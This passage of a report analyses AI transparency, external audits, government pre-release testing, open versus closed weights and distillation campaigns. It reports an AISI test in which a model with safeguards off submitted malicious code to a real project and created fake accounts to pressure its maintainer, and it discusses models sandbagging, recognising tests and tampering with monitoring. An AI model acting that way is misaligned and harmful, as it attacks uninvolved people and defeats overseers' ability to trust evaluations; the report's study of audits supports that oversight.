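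Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, 1.2 trillion tokens, but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, though Mistral's flagship had also changed from an open model to a closed one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public promises. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the overall average is, but they are old, since every company in the table chose its model in the spring of 2025.

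### Why companies keep information back

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same response to 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Google argued that exact figures for computing power and model size, combined with the design and a summary of the data, could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its approach.

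DeepSeek publishes almost exactly that combination. But an open-weight developer gains little by hiding its model's size and design, because anyone who downloads the model can work them out, whereas Google would be giving up a secret. IBM disclosed even more than DeepSeek, including the roughly $10 million it spent on an eight-billion-parameter model. But IBM's model is small and well behind the frontier, so the company has fewer secrets worth copying than Google or Anthropic.

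Copyright better explains why developers don't disclose their training data, since it affects open and closed developers alike. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. If a company listed every source, other authors and publishers could see whether they had grounds to sue. The public has no reason to accept this secrecy just because it protects the company. Companies that publish detailed risk tests may likewise worry that someone harmed by their model will use the results in court.

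Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. Google warned that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. Publishing step-by-step results from a biological weapons test could also be dangerous. But secrecy about security measures in general is harder to defend. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can do this with little or no loss of security.

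Customers can also push companies to disclose more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the three highest scores, sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from, which most chatbot users never do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and regulators have been able to fine developers since August 2026. Anyone who offers a new model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data. The EU's template for this summary includes the main datasets and a list of the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that build on their models.

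Open-source models are exempt from the last two duties, but not from the data summary or the copyright policy. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. A licence like Muse Spark Open's, which requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement, would probably not qualify.

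The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run came within about 3% of that threshold, and later training may have pushed the total past it. The strongest open models will increasingly have the same duties as closed ones. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, but they send most of this information to regulators rather than the public.

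California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks. It applies to both open and closed developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, in a system card or elsewhere. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. By the earlier calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of the computing power that would bring its developer under this law. A separate Californian law, A.B. 2013, requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data.

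Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. The public will see only an annual summary without company names, and the first is not due until 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new state office will publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

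These laws have already changed some documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover both California's law and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework after the code listed it. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed any of it, so they have to show in some other way that they comply.

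The EU's data summary could change the Index's results the most, because it covers the subject companies disclose least about and applies whether or not they publish their weights. Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in future editions. The laws on safety frameworks will probably change less at the largest companies, which already published such documents, though breaking a promise can now have legal consequences.

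### Mathematical proofs and safety claims

A closed developer can sometimes publish a result that anyone can check without using its model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They solve or make progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

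About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the manuscript, but this takes only the documents and a knowledge of mathematics.

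OpenAI's account of how the model found the proofs is harder to check. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them. Only OpenAI has the records of the failures, so outsiders must trust the company about the other 91%.

Most safety claims are also about what a model does across many attempts, including ones that outsiders never see. Suppose a developer says that its model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a single failure, because

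(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even then, the result would apply only to similar tasks. An attacker may deliberately try thousands of unusual requests until one works.

A claim that a model is dangerous can be much easier to check. If a developer says its model can break into a web browser, the developer can send the attack code to the browser's maker, who can run it.

Outsiders can at least run their own safety tests on an open-weight model, but they can't use the safeguard-free version of Opus 5 that Anthropic keeps for some of its own tests, or search the company's logs for the attempts to get around restrictions. An auditor checking claims based on either would need access that the public does not have.

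## What external audits and government tests can establish

An external auditor can examine the logs, records and unreleased models that a developer keeps from the public. Financial auditors have long worked this way. They read a company's confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the accounts themselves. In AI, most outside testers get little more access than an ordinary customer, and few examine the company as well as the model.

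### The steps of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how outsiders could audit the companies with the most capable models. Several of its 48 contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and those organisations would gain from more auditing.

Suppose a developer says that it tested a new model's hacking ability properly and followed its own safety rules when releasing it. An audit of that claim would have five steps:

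1. The auditor and the developer agree on the scope, meaning which risks, models and parts of the company the audit covers. Before any testing, the auditor writes down what would count as a failure.
2. The developer provides access to the model, documents and staff. Auditors may have to work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops. If the developer withholds something without good reason, the auditor should count that against it.
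3. The auditor repeats some of the developer's hacking tests, runs others that the developer cannot see, and checks that customers are getting the same model. To find out whether the company followed its rules, the auditor reads the release records and interviews the people involved.
4. The developer reads a draft, corrects factual errors and supplies evidence that the auditor missed. The auditor decides what to change and keeps a record of the developer's objections.
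5. The auditor reports the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and how much confidence they deserve. The company's board gets the full report, regulators sometimes do too, and the public gets a version without the secrets.

The correction step protects a company from an auditor's careless mistakes, but it also lets the company argue for milder conclusions. A record of the company's objections lets an oversight body see whether the auditor gave way.

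Audits of AI developers go out of date quickly. A developer can loosen a filter or connect a model to a new tool within days, and either change can make the model riskier. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when something important changes.

An accurate audit can also mislead if it leaves out part of what the company runs. The auditor might confirm that a company guards its main chatbot well and never see a less restricted version made for one customer. Or the public API might be secure while the weights are stored on a poorly protected server. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how its managers make decisions.

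### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds, and its terms are the usual way to describe that access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as an API customer does. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and internal test results.

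| Question | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public model answer harmful requests? | API | The auditor can send requests and read the answers |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter stop the request? | API with the filters switched off | A customer sees only the combined result |
| What could the model do if someone trained it further? | Fine-tuning | A few examples can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed |
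| Does the model know more than its answers show? | Weights and internal calculations | It may represent information that it does not state |
| Did the training data include illegal images or pirated books? | Data and records | The weights contain no list of sources |
| Did managers overrule the safety team? | Records and interviews | Nothing about the decision is in the model |
| Does the company use a riskier model internally? | Records of computing use and interviews | Outsiders may not know the model exists |

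Black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. Through an API, the auditor can compare answers to many pairs of prompts, but the next pair might still reveal a difference. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish the two kinds of user. If they don't, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to them. However, researchers are still developing such methods and cannot yet explain a large model's calculations thoroughly.

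*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives the auditor concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Black-box testing also works on models of any design and carries less risk of a leak than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since an API is enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers to ordinary users, but not to find out what a thief could do with its weights.

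A developer can give auditors most of the benefits of white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. The auditor sends a testing program to the developer, which runs it on its own servers and returns the results. Auditors could first practise on a mock model. For more flexible work, they could visit the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. However, Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

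Anyone can study an open-weight model this closely, but answering questions about overruled staff, secret models or unpublished training data still requires the developer's cooperation, so publishing the weights replaces only part of an audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would still be needed even if system cards improved. Some details, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon, should stay secret, and others mean little to people without expert knowledge. A company that chooses what to publish can also play down a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less adequate as developers keep dangerous models for internal use and as models get better at deliberately doing badly on tests. The OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so no customer could have tested it.

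They propose four levels of audit. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and selected documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
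| Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years, several million dollars a year | The weights of every model, and any record or person | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, including the chips, with unannounced inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

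At the limited level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the moderate level, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests. At the high level, the auditor can look into anything and follows major decisions as they happen. The very high level is for cases where the auditor has to assume the company may be cheating. It resembles inspections under an arms treaty, and the United States and China might need something like it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

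The two highest levels are not yet practical because an auditor would need to know about every major training run. This requires reliable records of what a company's chips have been doing, which the company cannot alter. Auditors would also need secure ways to work with a full-sized model. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software that lets a tester and a developer run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that no customer used. The dates for these levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

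Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for all frontier developers and moderate audits for the leading ones. A moderate audit would cost about $1 million, which is almost nothing compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised in November 2026 but a tenth of the roughly $10 million IBM spent on its small Granite model. A law requiring moderate audits of every developer would therefore favour the largest companies.

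The paper counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best, which includes the leading open-weight models. But its levels are designed for closed models, and only part of the scheme applies to models that anyone can download. Auditors can examine published weights without any special arrangement with the developer. An open-weight developer could still benefit from an audit of its records and unreleased models, and the best time for one is before publication, when it can still decide not to release the weights.

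### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor that depends on one developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed the danger of auditors relying on a few large clients. In other fields, a common guideline is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI might find this impossible because there are only a few large clients.

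The paper recommends several safeguards:

- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- People wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.
- Payment does not depend on the findings, and eventually comes from someone other than the audited company.
- Standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.
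- An oversight body accredits auditors, inspects their work and can bar them.

The rule on shares is hard to apply because many of the people who understand these systems used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. The paper would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Payment matters more, because an auditor who wants next year's contract may be lenient even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. The paper called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

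### What outside testers have found

Brundage and colleagues write that by December 2025 most outside testers had only API access and worked under confidential contracts, and that some developers did not name their testers. The paper describes METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits at the limited level. METR employs three of the paper's contributors. Outsiders had also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models.

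Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested closed models before release, and developers have let government testers read internal documents and a model's written reasoning. The two institutes found safety problems while the developers could still act on the results, and the developers fixed those problems.

Two AISI tests in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn from a model without its usual safeguards. In July, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 access to the internet with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection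 to the test did not make it attack less often.

Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. The models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. More tests of the same kind may not settle which, but an auditor with white-box access could at least look for evidence in the models' internal calculations.

On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The models had no safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. The result is good evidence that the models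 are dangerous without safeguards, but the test did not measure whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal.

Neither test examined whether Anthropic or OpenAI had followed its own safety rules. Governments could check this too, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the industry. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, and prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in finance.

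### Pre-release tests in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system for testing the strongest models before release. Under the order, government agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, which the two sides choose together. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land.

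Thirty days is enough for some useful work. CAISI published its assessment of the open-weight GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. But a month is too short for a moderate audit. The order's test also covers only hacking, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, and the White House said it was not conducting "AI model oversight", according to the law firm King & Spalding. But developers have strong reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. By October, Conner (2026) was treating the arrangement as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's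 New De Facto AI*. The government had already shown in June that it could restrict a model after release, when it issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 4 August, White House officials showed the finished framework to staff from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. A model under review must stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

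The framework exempts open-weight models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people who knew the policy. The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said that open models might face review if their abilities jumped. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) mentioned reports that the White House was preparing to include them. Two months later the framework was still secret, and Conner listed which models it covered among the open questions.

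### Arguments about the exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed developer controls the model the government tests, whereas people modify an open model after its release and connect it to new tools. The government's results could then be out of date within days and still make users feel safe. Oktenli also argues that compulsory testing would burden small American developers and help China. He proposes that the government encourage open developers to publish tests that others can repeat, and focus its own testing on complete systems that can act, such as an AI agent with passwords and network access.

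Testing only the original version of an open model is not enough, because others can modify it. Testing is still useful, since a government could also test modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Closed models also change after testing, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire.

The timing of the test is a stronger reason to include open models. Once the weights are public, CAISI can examine them without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. Exempting open models therefore means losing only the chance to test them before release, when a bad result could still stop the weights from spreading.

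Commentators disagree about who gains from the exemption. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* read the exemption as a possible sign that the government wanted more American open models. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American framework could not have made Chinese developers submit their models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, and that restrictions on using Chinese models were a separate fight.

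Many people object more to the secrecy of the White House's AI framework. The White House gave the details only to participating companies, so researchers and American allies had to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Smaller developers complained to Fortune that companies that had seen the rules might get a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

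Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, because publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train for the tests, while publishing the rules would do neither. The secrecy also limits what the tests can achieve, since the government may learn from them that a model is dangerous, but a hospital that wants to buy the model learns nothing.

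### Legal duties and the Paris Call

Few laws require frontier developers to hire outside evaluators. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's required bias audits of hiring software as an early example, but that law covers only one use of AI. California's S.B. 1047 would have required yearly independent audits, but the state's current law on frontier AI only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

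The European Union goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, appoint independent experts and demand access. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few people have the necessary skills.

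Britain's testing remains voluntary, although Levi and colleagues consider AISI's role more established than the American framework.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The signatories agreed to alert one another to serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". A company could therefore judge outside testing inappropriate for its next model without clearly breaking its promise. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

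### Audits as a substitute for open weights

Seger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that giving auditors special access to a model could bring some of the benefits of opening it without the dangers. If audits could do everything open weights do, there would be little reason to publish the weights of the strongest models. How far audits can replace open weights depends on what people want from openness.

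Audits are often better than open release for checking a developer's safety claims. An auditor who can read company records and interview staff can find out whether the company protects its unreleased models from theft or ignored an employee's warning, which no one can learn by studying a downloaded model. An audit also doesn't require giving criminals a copy of the model.

But auditors examine only the questions in their scope. Open weights let anyone investigate a question that neither the developer nor the auditor thought worth paying for, such as how well a model performs in Māori. They also let other researchers repeat the work. Readers of an audit of a closed model usually have to trust the auditor, and a small group of auditors may overlook the same problems.

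An audit can give a customer reasonable confidence about privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and an auditor could check that the company deletes it afterwards. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not need a deletion promise or an audit, because it does not send its data to the model's developer.

An audit does much less for users who want continuity. An auditor can confirm that a company has kept its promises so far, but cannot give customers a right that the company never offered. Even a perfect audit report on Fable 5 would not have kept it running during the June suspension, and a good audit would not stop a developer from raising its prices or retiring a model that a laboratory needs for an unfinished experiment.

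An auditor may also be allowed to fine-tune a closed model to look for hidden dangers, but this does not let a customer fine-tune it for a local language. During the July break-in, Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse the attacker's commands, but the closed models refused because of their filters. Certifying that those filters worked well would not have got the commands analysed.

Closed developers could offer some of these benefits separately. They could promise to keep old versions available for a fixed number of years, allow more fine-tuning through their APIs, or give security teams access before an emergency. Brundage and colleagues mention custom models whose weights the developer places in a data centre the customer controls. This gives the customer more privacy and may let them keep working if the developer's own service fails. But each extra copy of the weights is another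 target for thieves, and a school or small charity is unlikely to get such a deal.

Whether an audit is enough therefore depends on what someone needs to know. A person who worries that a stranger will use a model to make a weapon needs to know that the safeguards work, and publishing the weights could put that person in more danger. A hospital that relies on the model also needs to know that it will still have access next year, which requires an enforceable contract or a capable open model as a backup.

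## What open and closed developers learn from each other

Competitors study frontier models, as customers and auditors do, and they learn different things from open and closed ones. An open-weight developer gives its rivals the model itself and often explains how it trained the model. A closed developer publishes less, but anyone can see what its product does, and customers can collect the product's answers.

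### A training method that spread

In February 2024, researchers at DeepSeek published a way to train models by trial and error called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about an open model for mathematics. The usual method needed a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well the first was likely to do. GRPO works without one. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares the answers:

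advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers like the two correct ones more likely and answers like the other six less likely.

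DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1. In June 2025, the paper *Magistral* described how the French company Mistral had used a modified version to train Magistral Medium, a reasoning model whose weights it kept closed. Mistral adjusted the formula and skipped questions that the model always or never got right, since the model learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. Mistral built this closed model using an open developer's research, without paying for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell how often they do the same.

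Open developers also learn from one another. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that many Chinese companies build on their peers' published ideas. In Silicon Valley, he writes, technical secrets spread more informally, when employees of rival companies chat with friends after work.

Closed developers show their rivals what works just by releasing a product. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning, but everyone could see that reasoning at length helped the model solve hard problems. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and training method.

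### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*).

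A student that learns through an API usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so training reduces

−log *q*(chosen word).

Suppose the teacher model gives "rose" a 70% chance of being the next word and "increased" 25%. A developer with the teacher's weights can train the student model on both probabilities at once. A developer using an API sees only a single word each time and needs many more answers to get the same information. Closed developers can therefore distil open models more thoroughly than open developers can distil closed ones, although they gain less if the open model is weaker.

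Distillation through an API usually has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and prepares thousands of tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It removes wrong or repetitive answers.
4. It trains the student to produce answers like the rest.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that grading requires a strong model when the task is hard to check, such as converting a whole program to another language.

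Many developers distil other companies' models. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models owe much to Chinese open-weight models, and that Ai2 trained Olmo on outputs from both open and closed models. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly". The dispute is mostly about permission. Permissive licences allow people to train on an open model's outputs, while closed developers generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Lambert thinks the real offence is using false identities or tricks to extract a model's hidden reasoning. He objects to calling this a "distillation attack" because the term makes an ordinary research technique sound criminal.

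### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that ran networks of accounts and replaced any that were banned. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

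In a letter to senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million more exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. The alleged methods included secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and buying transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US agencies separately accused six Chinese companies that month.

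DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI, but its reply does not cover the 2026 accusations. It told the reviewers of its 2025 Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web text used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-generated material.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected US officials' accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

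Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, but the timing raises a fair objection to this part of the case against Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That was too little time to train a model as large as Kimi K3 from scratch, but Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, or answers from older Claude models throughout.

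Zhipu's and Anthropic's accounts could also both be true. Zhipu attributed GLM-5.3's improvement to additional training, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling the hacking abilities of leading US models. Additional training can include training on another model's outputs.

Anthropic announced new defences in the same October post, and early evidence suggested that they had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. After the company restricted access to Claude's reasoning, distillers obtained 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Only Anthropic can check these figures, and they cannot include campaigns it failed to detect.

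Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. Lambert recalls that researchers had built early studies of reasoning on Gemini before Google stopped showing the model's reasoning.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Lambert disagrees. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which makes 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three companies Anthropic named in February. The total hides large differences between them:

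| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

For comparison, Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3 to follow instructions. MiniMax's share could have improved a model substantially, while Lambert expected DeepSeek's to have a negligible effect. CNAS argues that even a third of the total would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. But DeepSeek collected less than a third, and Lambert estimated that its share was smaller than R1's dataset.

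Lambert also gives a technical reason to doubt that distillation is crucial. In trial-and-error training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot replace them with Claude's answers. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Training on another model's answers can also make the model being trained worse, so using them well takes research. Yet earlier the same month, Lambert wrote that distillation probably explained a large portion of how open models kept up, though he expected it to matter less as trial-and-error training grew. The two posts are consistent only if distillation was already becoming less important.

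CNAS infers the opposite from the companies' behaviour, since skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly put so much effort into distillation if it brought them nothing. A researcher at Fudan University has also urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but a company may find it worthwhile even if it saves only a few weeks.

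Measuring directly how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the original model. Comparing test scores doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding, which may be easy to distil, but their developers may also have concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

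Anthropic's October defences may provide better evidence. If open models depend heavily on Claude's reasoning, their lag should grow once distillers lose access to most of it. The best open model was still about three months behind in early December, but its developer could have collected data before October or used other closed models. If the lag has stayed steady by the middle of 2027, that would strongly suggest that open developers can progress without much distillation, provided that other closed developers' defences also work.

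### Sharing safety work and capability work

When Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning, it makes copying harder for rivals but also hides reasoning that safety researchers could study. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why it matters what developers share. Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term. But as AI approached much greater capabilities, he expected openness about safety methods to have different effects from openness about code and science.

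His argument concerns the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and needs four months to make its next model safe. It can do that work and still be first. If it had published its training methods and its lead had shrunk to two months, it would have to choose between the safety work and its lead. Publishing a safety method that cuts the work from four months to one would have the opposite effect, because even a developer with a short lead could afford it. (The numbers are invented.)

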